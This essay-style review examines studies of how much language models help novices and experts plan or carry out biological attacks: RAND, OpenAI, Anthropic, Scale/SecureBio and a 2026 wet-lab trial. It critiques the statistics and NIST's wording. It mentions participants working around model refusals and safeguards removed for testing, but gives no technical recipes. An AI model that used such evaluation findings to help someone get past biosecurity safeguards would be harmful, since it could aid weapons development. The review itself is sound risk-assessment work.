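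The second condition is also sound, but the essay's illustration of it is misleading. In that illustration, lack of knowledge makes up 0.1% of the difficulty of making a weapon, so a model can remove only that 0.1%. But the chances of success at independent steps multiply, so doubling one of them doubles the overall chance, however hard the other steps are. The effect of a model therefore depends on how many would-be attackers fail for lack of knowledge, which none of the three studies measured. If 90% would get past that step without AI, even a perfect tutor could raise the overall chance by only about 11%, but if 10% would, it could multiply the chance by ten.

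Gopal and colleagues anticipated the objection that all the information was already public. They argued that language models simplify material for non-experts, save them from searching through many pages, and help them judge quickly whether an idea is feasible, not that models reveal unobtainable facts. On this view, the barrier for a novice is the work of finding, understanding and combining information, and synthesised guidance removes it.

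This is a good answer to the claim that public information is harmless, but it does not make up for the missing comparison group. If guidance is the real barrier, novices with a model should do better than novices with a search engine in the same time, and researchers can test that. RAND and OpenAI published comparisons with internet-only groups in 2024.

The argument is also in some tension with the focus on refusals, because much of what a tutor does is answer ordinary questions about laboratory work, which a well-safeguarded model would answer for any biology student. The more the danger comes from tutoring, the less refusals protect against it, although a company that hosts its own model can at least watch for suspicious patterns of use.

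Gopal and colleagues also claimed that ease and apparent feasibility affect behaviour. A model might add to the risk if it led more people to attempt an attack, even if it did not improve their chances of success. A test of how well volunteers perform an assigned task cannot detect this effect.

### The demand for an explicit threat model

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed the published evidence and called for researchers to provide a threat model, an explicit account of how a particular kind of AI system would increase the risk, and a sound way to test it. Soice and colleagues' exercise had the beginnings of a threat model, in which a chatbot helps an untrained person to plan, but Peppin and colleagues criticized the exercise for lacking the "critical baseline" of information available without a language model. They also wanted research to cover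 every step from a malicious idea to the release of an agent, and knew of no empirical study that connected access to information with the later steps.

An explicit threat model would help because the same fact can support opposite conclusions. Gopal and colleagues cited an estimate that "as many as" 30,000 researchers have the laboratory skills to assemble an influenza virus. Peppin and colleagues, citing other sources, used the same number to suggest that "only" 30,000 people have the relevant skills and materials. The number is large if the concern is trained people who lack a plan, but small if the concern is the general public, most of whom would still have a lot to learn.

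Peppin and colleagues stated that dismissing the risk would be irresponsible, but their conclusion that the language models of 2024 posed no immediate risk was firmer than their evidence allowed. They criticised the existing studies as immature and small, then relied on the lack of statistically significant uplift in some of the same studies. Weak methods make both alarming and reassuring results uncertain. Peppin and colleagues also called for evidence on the whole chain of steps leading to an attack, which nobody can fully provide because a trial that ends in an attack would be unethical. Researchers can test separate steps, including practical laboratory skill, but must estimate how the steps combine.

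Gopal and colleagues also withheld their checklist and most of the conversations because publishing them could help an attacker, so most readers cannot check how close the participants came. This was a sensible precaution, but it makes a comparison group more valuable, because researchers can publish two groups' scores without publishing their answers.

### The sentence in the Profile that this evidence supports

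The demonstrations support one sentence in the Profile's CBRN section, in which NIST writes that language models "could facilitate" the analysis or synthesis of public threat information, particularly by people without formal scientific training. Soice and colleagues showed non-scientists using chatbots to gather and organise such information. But if "facilitate" means making the work easier than a search engine does, their exercise cannot establish it. The GPT-4 system card has at least an informal comparison of that kind, and OpenAI's conclusion about people without scientific training is very close to NIST's wording. Linking to both would have supported NIST's sentence better.

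## Controlled comparisons scored on written work

Unlike the demonstrations, the two studies behind NIST's finding of "minimal assistance" had comparison groups. RAND and OpenAI each published one in January 2024, and in both, experts scored the participants' written work. Later trials with newer models found much larger differences between groups. The models had improved by then, but the early trials were also so small that they could easily have missed a real effect.

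### RAND's red-team study

Mouton, Lucas and Guest, in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, compared 12 teams of three researchers who played attackers. They wrote four scenarios, with attackers ranging from a doomsday cult to a private military company, and gave each to three teams. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two each had the internet and a different language model. Mouton and colleagues identified the models, which date from summer 2023, only as LLM A and LLM B. The teams had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work per member, to write a plan for a biological attack.

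Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans on a nine-point scale. Scores of 1 to 3 meant a plan was untenable, 4 to 6 problematic, and 7 to 9 satisfactory. The main measure, viability, was the square root of the product of the biological and operational scores. A plan with scores of 5 and 1 gets about 2.2, whereas an ordinary average would be 3. This measure is sensible because a plan with good biology but hopeless logistics would still fail.

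| Average score (1–9) | Internet only | With LLM A | With LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viability | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |
| Biological feasibility | 4.13 | 3.63 | 3.13 |
| Operational feasibility | 3.06 | 3.94 | 2.81 |

The eight teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower on viability, on average, than the four without one (p = 0.64). If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time. Teams with LLM A scored 0.12 points higher on viability than the internet-only teams (p = 0.87), and teams with LLM B scored 0.56 points lower (p = 0.25). The largest advantage for teams with a model was on operational feasibility, where those with LLM A scored 0.88 points higher, but this was not significant either (p = 0.14). None of the teams wrote a satisfactory plan.

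The chat logs help explain the scores. LLM A refused many detailed questions, so its users mostly went back to searching the internet. LLM B refused less often, but its users had to check its answers, and some thought it had slowed them down. Half of the study therefore compared the internet alone with the internet plus an assistant that often refused to help. Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested models without guardrails.

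The make-up of the teams seems to have mattered more than the models. Mouton and colleagues added three teams to one of the scenarios, all with access to a model. Two had little experience with either biology or language models and scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third knew language models very well but had no background in biology or operations, and scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams. Its score is probably a little inflated, because only four experts marked the plan and they skipped the joint discussion that had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues attributed the team's success mainly to diligent reading of published research, not to the model.

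The study had no inexperienced team working without a model, so it cannot show whether a model helps beginners. This is a serious gap for NIST's purposes, because the executive order behind the Profile emphasized the risk from non-experts.

Mouton and colleagues estimated that their sample could have detected a difference of about 1.0 point, and that detecting one of 0.22 would take a sample ten times as large. Both estimates are somewhat optimistic. A true difference of one point would have reached significance only about half the time. The test statistic for the 0.22-point difference was 0.49, and it grows with the square root of the sample size, so a tenfold increase would bring it to about 1.5. Reaching the usual threshold of about 1.96 would take a sample 16 times as large.

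Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the language models of summer 2023. The low absolute scores support this better than the comparison does, since none of the eight teams with a model wrote a satisfactory plan. But with only eight teams, there would be a one-in-ten chance of none succeeding even if a quarter of such teams could write a satisfactory plan. The researchers conceded that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

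They also pointed out that such attacks are very rare. Of 209,706 terrorist attacks recorded over 50 years, only 36 used a biological weapon (about 0.02%, although the study prints 0.0001%). Something seems to stop nearly everyone from using one, but the figure doesn't show what. If the obstacle is usually missing know-how, the rarity of past attacks is little reason for reassurance about a technology that might supply it.

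### OpenAI's trial

In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), 100 people worked alone. Half were biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned 25 people from each group to use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other 25 to use only the internet. Everyone attempted five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, in a supervised session of up to five hours.

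The biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific, which had also supplied some of RAND's team members, wrote the tasks and the marking scheme. The human markers did not know who had used a model. OpenAI reported five outcome measures:

- accuracy, meaning whether an answer included the key steps
- completeness, meaning whether it included the necessary details
- innovation
- time taken
- difficulty, as rated by the participants themselves

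Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy than experts without it, on a ten-point scale, and the gain for students was 0.25 points. Completeness scores rose by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. OpenAI found no clear effect on the other three measures, and none of the differences was statistically significant under its method. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift".

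The accuracy scores are better evidence than the completeness scores. OpenAI warned that language models tend to write long answers, while people who search the internet do not always write down every detail they find, so completeness may have improved partly because the answers were longer. Writing more was less likely to raise accuracy scores, because participants who missed a basic step got no credit for later steps that would not work without it.

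The experts gained more than the students, but the two groups used different models. OpenAI gave the experts a research-only version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals. The difference in gains therefore does not show that expertise makes a model more useful. The students, whose median age was 25, were also more educated and experienced than OpenAI had intended, and OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions from their results. Neither this study nor RAND's compared true beginners with and without a model.

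The trial probably understated GPT-4's usefulness, because the model could not browse the internet or use other tools, and a few participants who had access to it never used it. The trial does not support the earlier impression from the *GPT-4 Technical Report* that the model could save hours of research, since participants took as long with it as without it. However, the tasks took only 20 to 30 minutes each, so the trial could not have shown a saving of hours.

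### The dispute over OpenAI's statistics

OpenAI ran a separate test for each task, group and measure, then applied a Bonferroni correction, which limits false positives by dividing the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will look significant when there is no real effect. The correction would lower the threshold for each of those tests to 0.5%. OpenAI said in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that measure and so needed no correction.

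Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued in February 2024 that this footnote undermined the reassuring headline. The correction is meant for researchers who try many comparisons without a clear hypothesis and report whichever one works. OpenAI had an obvious hypothesis from the start, that a model makes people more accurate. Marcus thought OpenAI had used the wrong test, probably by accident, and so had under-reported the risk. He also objected that a trial can never prove the absence of an effect, especially with 25 people in a group.

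He was right about the main point, that whether GPT-4 helped with a particular task and whether it helped overall are different questions, and only the first calls for a correction across tasks. The overall question matters more for a company trying to find out if its product is dangerous. OpenAI came close to agreeing when it wrote that missing a danger may be far worse than raising a false alarm, whereas conventional statistics mainly guard against false alarms.

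Some of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. He noted that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, and compared this to five coin flips all coming up tails, which has a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 50 experts did all five tasks, so the five results are not independent. If the 25 with GPT-4 happened to be slightly better biologists, they would tend to do better on every task.

Marcus also pointed to one task on which four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached a high score, compared with one of the 25 without it, and suggested reading this as a fourfold increase in success. If GPT-4 made no difference, chance would still produce a split at least this favourable to it about one time in six. He also chose the task because its result was striking, and corrections for multiple tests are meant to guard against that kind of selection.

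The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security was referring to the same pattern when it told NIST that experts with GPT-4 scored higher on "all five metrics". The phrase is easy to misread, because the metrics match OpenAI's five tasks, not its five outcome measures, and GPT-4 made no clear difference on three of those measures.

Walsh (2024) summarised the dispute in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, saying that the results would have been significant without the correction, but OpenAI's footnote covers only total accuracy. OpenAI also used one-sided tests, which test only for improvement and so make significance easier to reach. GPT-4 probably improved experts' accuracy somewhat, but the trial could not measure the size of the improvement well.

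### What a result without significance can rule out

To justify NIST's phrase "minimal assistance", a trial has to be precise enough to rule out a large effect.

Suppose that scores in OpenAI's trial had a spread (standard deviation) of 2 points. This is an assumption for the sake of the example and not OpenAI's figure. With 25 people in each group, the smallest true difference that the trial would have a four-in-five chance of detecting is

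2.8 × 2 × √(2/25) ≈ 1.6 points.

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the usual 5% significance threshold, and 0.84, for the four-in-five chance of detection. The square root accounts for chance variation in both groups' averages. It shrinks slowly as the groups grow, so halving the smallest detectable difference takes four times as many people.

The experts' gain in accuracy was 0.88 points, little more than half of 1.6. If GPT-4 did improve experts' accuracy by that much, a trial of this size would miss the effect about two times in three, or more than four times in five with a threshold corrected for ten tests. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting the gain, a trial would need about 81 people in each group for the experts' 0.88 points and about 1,000 for the students' 0.25. A statistically non-significant result was therefore the most likely outcome whether GPT-4 gave experts no help or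 a moderate amount.

The 95% confidence interval is more informative than the result of the significance test. Under the same assumption, the interval for the experts' gain runs from about −0.2 to +2.0 points. The trial is therefore compatible with a model that gives experts no help and with one that raises their scores by two points out of ten, which would be more than minimal. OpenAI's phrase "at most a mild uplift" has the same problem, because the data do not establish that upper limit.

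RAND's result better supports NIST's word. The published figures imply an interval of roughly −1.2 to +0.8 points for the two models together, so an average gain of more than one point on the nine-point scale is unlikely. However, the interval for LLM A alone extends almost two points in either direction, and the result applies to models that refused many of the questions.

Even a mild average gain can matter. An attacker needs only one very good plan, so the number of people who reach a high standard is more important than the average. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. About 7% of people would then score 8 or more. If everyone's score rose by 0.88 points, that share would roughly double, to about 14%. In OpenAI's study, more participants scored at least 8 for accuracy with GPT-4 on almost every task, although again the differences were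 not significant.

To justify the word "minimal", NIST or the researchers would first have had to decide how large a gain matters, and OpenAI acknowledged that nobody knew. If the smallest gain that mattered were one point out of ten, and GPT-4 gave no help, OpenAI would have needed about 63 people in each group for a four-in-five chance of showing that the gain was smaller than that. That number is feasible, though expensive for a trial that also needs background checks and supervised sessions. Larger trials also teach more people about biological threats, which was one of OpenAI's reasons for stopping at 100 participants.

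NIST would have been more accurate, though less reassuring, if it had written that two small studies found no clear effect but could not rule out a moderate one.

### Anthropic's plan-writing trials

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has repeatedly run trials in which participants draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. In the two trials described in its *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, from early 2025, participants had 12 hours over two days. Anthropic reported some uplift for novices. According to a summary on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*, participants with the model scored about 2.1 times as high as those without it. But even the best plan contained mistakes that would have caused it to fail.

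The results were more worrying for the Claude 4 models, released in May 2025. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reported that participants with these models scored much higher than the internet-only group and made substantially fewer critical failures, or errors serious enough to ruin a plan. The effect was strongest with Claude Opus 4 and contributed to Anthropic's decision to release that model with stricter safeguards. Each group had only eight to ten people, according to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies' safety practices. The consulting firm Deloitte marked the plans.

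Groups this small can reveal only very large effects. With nine people in each and a spread of 2 points out of ten, the formula above gives a smallest detectable difference of about 2.6 points. This matters less when a trial finds a large difference than when it finds none, but the estimate of the difference is still rough. A ratio such as 2.1 is particularly unstable because it divides by the average score of a handful of people in the comparison group. A ratio also leaves out the scores themselves, so the same doubling could mean a rise from 20% to 40%, which is still a poor plan, or from 45% to 90%, which is a rather good one.

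Anthropic presented its Claude 4 results as an update to RAND's and attributed the change to better models. Better models probably explain most of the change, but differences between the trials could also have affected the comparison. Anthropic removed the safeguards for its trial, while RAND's teams had to work around refusals. RAND used mixed teams of researchers over seven weeks, and Anthropic used paid contractors over two days, with a different marking scheme.

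A trend within Anthropic's own series of trials would be more convincing, since the company controls the design, and a later trial on virology is consistent with one. *RSP Evaluations*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's 2026 report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, gives average scores ranging from 0.27 for the comparison group to 0.68 for the group that used Mythos Preview as an agent, where 1 is a perfect score. Participants averaged 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview, compared with 6.6 with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

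If attackers had to carry out their first draft exactly as written, a fall from 6.6 to 4.3 critical failures would make almost no difference, because a plan with four critical failures still fails. The risk would rise sharply only as the number approached zero. Real attackers could revise their plans, though, and fewer errors leave less to find and fix. How much the improvement matters therefore depends on whether a non-expert would notice the remaining errors, which can't be determined from a score for a written plan.

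Few outsiders can check these trials, because Anthropic withholds some of its thresholds and results as too sensitive to publish. The company also has a commercial stake in the outcome, but it is hard to say which result would favor it, since a finding of danger brings costs and also advertises a capable model. More trials by other companies would help. The Future of Life Institute listed one such trial by Anthropic and none by the six other developers it reviewed. Those six included OpenAI, so the review presumably did not count OpenAI's trial of GPT-4 from the year before.

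### The 2026 trial of novices

RAND and OpenAI had tested hardly any real beginners. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people who had little or no experience of complex biological experiments in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. "In silico" means that participants did everything at a computer. The work was mainly a collaboration between the AI company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio.

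Ten participants, mostly with degrees in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Each alternated between working with and without language models, so that differences in ability would largely cancel out. The other 47 participants had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. They took on longer coding and problem-solving tasks, and each worked either with language models or without them, but not both.

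Participants with access to models could use several at once, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through. Participants without model access could search the internet but had to avoid AI summaries in the search results. Time limits ranged from 90 minutes per question on several tests to 13 hours for the longest task.

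Overall, access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%, or about three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe this as being 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, the odds of a right answer with models divided by the odds without them. Its confidence interval runs from 2.63 to 6.87, and a ratio of 1 would mean no effect, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

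Participants with models did better on seven of the eight tests. The table gives average scores as percentages, with a dash where the paper's text does not give a figure.

| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts, internet only | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1 | 27.7 | 22.2 | – |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4 | 41.3 | 31.0 | 41.1 (average) |
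| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | 25.3 | 32.5 | 49.2 (best) |
| LAB-Bench | – | 42.2 | – | 60.5 (best) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | – | 27.8 | – | 21.1 (best) |
| ABC-Bench, one coding task | 16.7 | 77.8 | – | – |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2 | 53.4 | – | – |

Participants with models also did better on the remaining test, World Class Biology. The group with models did significantly better on one of the other two coding tasks in ABC-Bench, and neither group scored on the second.

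The exception was Long-Form Virology. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper for this task, and they suspect that this removed most of the models' advantage, because participants no longer had to find the relevant literature. If so, the benefit on the other tests may have come more from finding the right knowledge than from understanding it. The evidence for this general idea is weak, because it comes from a single test that only about 15 people attempted, and the researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions.

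### How far to trust the novice results

Novices with language models beat experts on three of the four tests for which there were expert scores. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use models, while the novices had up to 90 minutes on most of these tests. So a novice with a model and plenty of time can outscore a hurried expert without one, which is still remarkable given how badly the same novices did with the internet alone. But this doesn't mean novices have caught up with experts, since experts can use language models too.

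The written tests also had only ten participants, and usually two of them answered each question. The large number of questions makes it possible to measure precisely how much the models helped these ten people. It is less certain how well the result applies to others, especially since some of the participants had experience testing language models.

Participants also knew which condition they were in and may have tried harder when they had the more interesting tools. Extra effort seems unlikely to explain the full difference between 5% and 17%.

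Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards, and they conclude that the safeguards hardly hindered misuse. That conclusion is too strong. The figure comes from an automated reading of participants' notes, and the lack of any mention of difficulty is weak evidence that there was none. The same automated reading recorded refusals by language models in the notes of 22% of participants in the internet-only condition, who had no models to use. Many of the questions were also ordinary, if difficult, laboratory biology, which a well-designed safeguard should allow.

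The eight tests measured the kind of knowledge and problem-solving that someone working with dangerous organisms would need, much of which an honest biology student also needs. None required a plan of attack, and in this respect the trial is further from an actual attack than RAND's or Anthropic's. Its advantage is that the questions have known answers, so the result depends less on an expert's opinion of a piece of writing.

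Zhang and colleagues compared models with the internet for people without scientific training, a comparison that NIST's statement about such people lacked, and the models did much better. The models they tested date from mid-2025, a year after the Profile, so NIST's report of minimal assistance may have been accurate when it appeared, but it is wrong about later models on tasks of this kind.

### When the model does better without its user

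The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, the best model alone scored 49.2%, almost twice the 25.3% of novices with models. On LAB-Bench, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%. The average novice would have scored higher on either test by copying the best model's answers.

This comparison needs care because participants used several models and did not know which was best. Novices did about as well as the average model on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, and they beat even the best model on Humanity's Last Exam. The second result may not be a true exception, because some participants found questions from that exam online, which led the researchers to stop using it early.

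Some 83% of participants tried to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing different models' answers. Zhang and colleagues found that greater deference to the models was associated with better scores. In RAND's study, by contrast, checking was a sensible precaution against unreliable models, even if it slowed the teams down. A novice's judgement seems to become less valuable as models improve, because someone who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones will sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one.

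A trial with ordinary users can therefore underestimate what a model makes possible, because someone more skilled at using models, or merely more trusting of them, might get more out of them than the average participant did. The gap also complicates the usual argument for human trials, which is that a person can correct a model's mistakes and ask better questions, so a model tested alone might look less dangerous than it is. OpenAI chose to test people for this reason, but on several of these tests the models of 2025 looked more dangerous alone than when people used them.

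Trusting a model is riskier in a laboratory than in a test, though, because a confident mistake early in practical work can spoil every step after it, while a wrong multiple-choice answer loses only one mark. Participants with models were more confident than those without, and both groups were overconfident. Those who said they were 100% certain scored only about 45% with models and 35% without.

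## Trials in the laboratory

NIST predicts in the Profile that making and using chemical or biological agents "will continue to require" expertise, materials and infrastructure. It cites no experiment to support this prediction, and trials scored on written work cannot test it. A few researchers have since observed novices doing laboratory work. In the only large trial, which appeared in 2026, novices with language models completed the main tasks about as rarely as novices without them.

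### Why practical skill might be the real barrier

*Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a post by a University of Virginia researcher, describes the small decisions and troubleshooting steps that make up much laboratory skill but never reach a paper's methods section. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, adds muscle memory and sense memory, and argues that people learn these from a mentor at the bench, not from reading. Living cells are also sensitive to handling, so a novice whose experiment fails often cannot tell why. If a lack of these skills is what stops most people, a model that supplies only text removes a minor obstacle.

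Coaching might still lower the barrier. Some practical knowledge is missing from the literature only because nobody wrote it down, and a model can answer a beginner's questions as they come up or suggest from a photograph why an experiment failed. Revill and Jefferson made a related argument that information and communications technology in general had already eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge.

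Automated laboratories would reduce the need for practical skill. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, reported that robots and AI were running experiments around the clock, in fields from battery chemistry to cancer therapy, but questioned whether people could trust them to get the work right. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, lists AI-operated laboratories as a concern but still treats limited practical skill as a significant barrier for non-experts. Contract services, which perform laboratory steps for a fee, would have a similar effect to automation. In both cases, though, someone other than the attacker usually owns the equipment and could refuse the job.

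Jia, Bostock and Mak raise a different objection in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. Drawing on their team's roughly 60 years of combined laboratory experience, they argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only foundational skills, so inexperience was never a good safeguard. The 2026 trial provides some evidence on this claim, which is about how quickly beginners can learn the basics.

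### The randomised trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 153 people recruited from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from June to August 2025.

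The model group could use all the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. The internet group could search, watch videos and read forums, but could not post questions, and the researchers blocked its access to AI tools. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being randomly assigned to a group.

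The five tasks stood in for the stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence:

- measuring very small volumes of liquid accurately, as a warm-up
- keeping human cells alive over several generations (cell culture)
- assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning)
- producing a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself
- measuring the amount of RNA in a sample

Participants received an objective for each task but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The main measure, which the researchers registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks: cell culture, cloning and virus production.

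### Completion rates and partial gains

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The result is therefore compatible with models cutting a novice's chance of success by three quarters or more than doubling it.

The table's rates for each task come from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial. The ratios and intervals come from the paper.

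| Task | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |

The best evidence of a benefit is in cell culture, where the model group succeeded about six days sooner on average and with fewer attempts. The difference in completion rates was not quite significant, even on a one-sided test (p = 0.059). Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, 80% of the model group completed the task, compared with 63% of the control group, and this difference was significant (p = 0.025). But Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks, reasoning that each measures a separate skill. A Bonferroni correction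 for the four tasks after the warm-up would have lowered the significance threshold to 0.0125, which neither result meets.

The researchers also broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of these, the group with access to language models had more people reach the step than the group without (Active Site's summary gives 16 of 17). The steps follow one another, so a group with an early lead will tend to keep it, which makes these results weaker evidence than 21 independent ones would be. A statistical model that allowed for this gave a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that access to language models helped people get further.

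After seeing the results, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They concluded that the benefit was probably modest and that an effect above 2.6 times was unlikely. That conclusion is reasonable for the average novice on the average task, but it is less informative about the most able novices. In the internet group, 6.6% of participants completed all three core tasks, whereas only about 2% would have done so if success at cloning had been unrelated to success at virus production. Evidently the same few people did well at several hard tasks. Participants who scored higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning also did better at cell culture, while heavier use of the models did not predict success.

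### A result that surprised the experts

Before the results were known, 77 forecasters predicted a much larger effect. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a median forecast that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would complete the core tasks. Virologists' forecasts were furthest from the results, with medians of 30% and 40%. People with a record of accurate forecasting, but not necessarily any knowledge of biology, expected 8% and 16%.

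The virologists' error is a reason for caution about Jia and colleagues' argument, since people who have practised a skill for years may forget how hard it was to learn. But there were only 17 virologists, and the cell culture result gives the argument some support. Hong and colleagues expected cell culture to be difficult because it depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, skills people traditionally learn from a mentor. Yet more than half of the novices without AI succeeded. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, so watching someone else work may replace part of what a mentor teaches.

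After learning the results, forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their estimate rose to 0.7% when Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a repeat of the trial in 2026 in which 25% of people with models and 5% of people without them succeeded. So they thought novices' laboratory skill affected the risk, but that much of the risk depended on other things.

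### Missing skill or wrong advice

The trial's results seem to conflict with those of computer-based tests, in which Zhang and colleagues found that models more than tripled novices' accuracy. One explanation is that the models could produce the right answers but could not teach the manual skill. A reanalysis from November 2026 suggests that the models also often gave wrong answers.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, examines the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. It concentrates on a part of the cloning task that requires no manual skill, working out which pieces of DNA to combine. The original analysis recorded 56 people in the model group as having requested the right pieces. Only 12 of them succeeded, which made laboratory skill look like the main obstacle. But many had requested both right and wrong pieces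 and then used the wrong ones. By the paper's count, only 29 people used both the right pieces and a method that could have worked. The success rate at the practical stage was therefore as high as 41% (12 of 29), about twice what the original figures implied.

If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and then succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have completed the cloning task. That is 32% of the model group, compared with the 18% of the internet group who completed it. This estimate is optimistic because people who chose the right materials were probably more capable in other ways too. It still shows how much a model's mistakes about which materials to request could account for failures that look like poor laboratory technique.

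The distinction matters for forecasting because better models make fewer mistakes but might not remedy a lack of manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important errors and handle badly worded questions better, and they expect that a new trial could find more uplift. Before this reanalysis, the forecasters had predicted a success rate of only 7% for the model group in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. Those numbers now look low, though nobody has published such a repeat.

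### The Los Alamos pilot

OpenAI had planned a hands-on test well before this trial. When it released its o1-preview model in September 2024, it stated that creating a biological or chemical threat takes "hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace", which is close to NIST's position. This may have been true, but OpenAI had not tested it. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, OpenAI was still developing a laboratory evaluation with Los Alamos National Laboratory at the time and had relied on multiple-choice tests instead.

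*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), published in December, appears to report the results of that collaboration. Ten Los Alamos employees without laboratory experience attempted a three-day task, making harmless bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Five could use the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and the other five could use only the internet. On the first attempt, three people with the model and one without it completed all three days. After a second attempt, the totals were four with the model and three without it.

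The study counted participants as successful if the product was detected in their final sample, and the results table lists confirmed detection for only three people with the model and two without. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur by chance half the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which would tend to hide any difference between the groups. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledged that the task was too easy without AI to be a good measure of uplift.

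The study is more useful for its observations. An earlier version of ChatGPT that worked with video and speech repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model mostly avoided such mistakes, but its long answers slowed people down. The researchers argued that studies like theirs should describe how AI changes people's work rather than aim for statistical significance. Close observation helps explain failures, as the reanalysis of the larger trial also showed, but measuring how much AI raises someone's chance of success still requires a comparison between groups.

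Hong and colleagues also cite hands-on studies by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, and describe the earlier work overall as small, short or both. Their own trial is therefore the main evidence.

### Limits of a novice trial

The low completion rates are the trial's main statistical weakness. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to complete the core tasks, and their sample was large enough to detect a difference of that size. At the rates they found, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in completion from 6.6% to 13.2%.

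Its results also go out of date quickly. Four new leading models came out while the trial was running, and the paper appeared six months after the last session. In reflections published by METR (2026), a member of the trial team proposed running such trials about every six months to check the faster tests that companies run on each new model. The trial cost $1.9 million, but the team member considered skilled staff a greater constraint than money, since four people had worked on it for more than a year.

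The participants were also beginners, who often cannot recognise a wrong answer or think of the right follow-up question. A trained biologist can do both and so might gain more from the same model, but might also gain less because they already have the skills. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. That finding concerns ordinary science and does not rule out a large benefit for a few experts on a dangerous project. The METR piece called for pilot trials with experts, which would be harder to recruit for, score and run safely.

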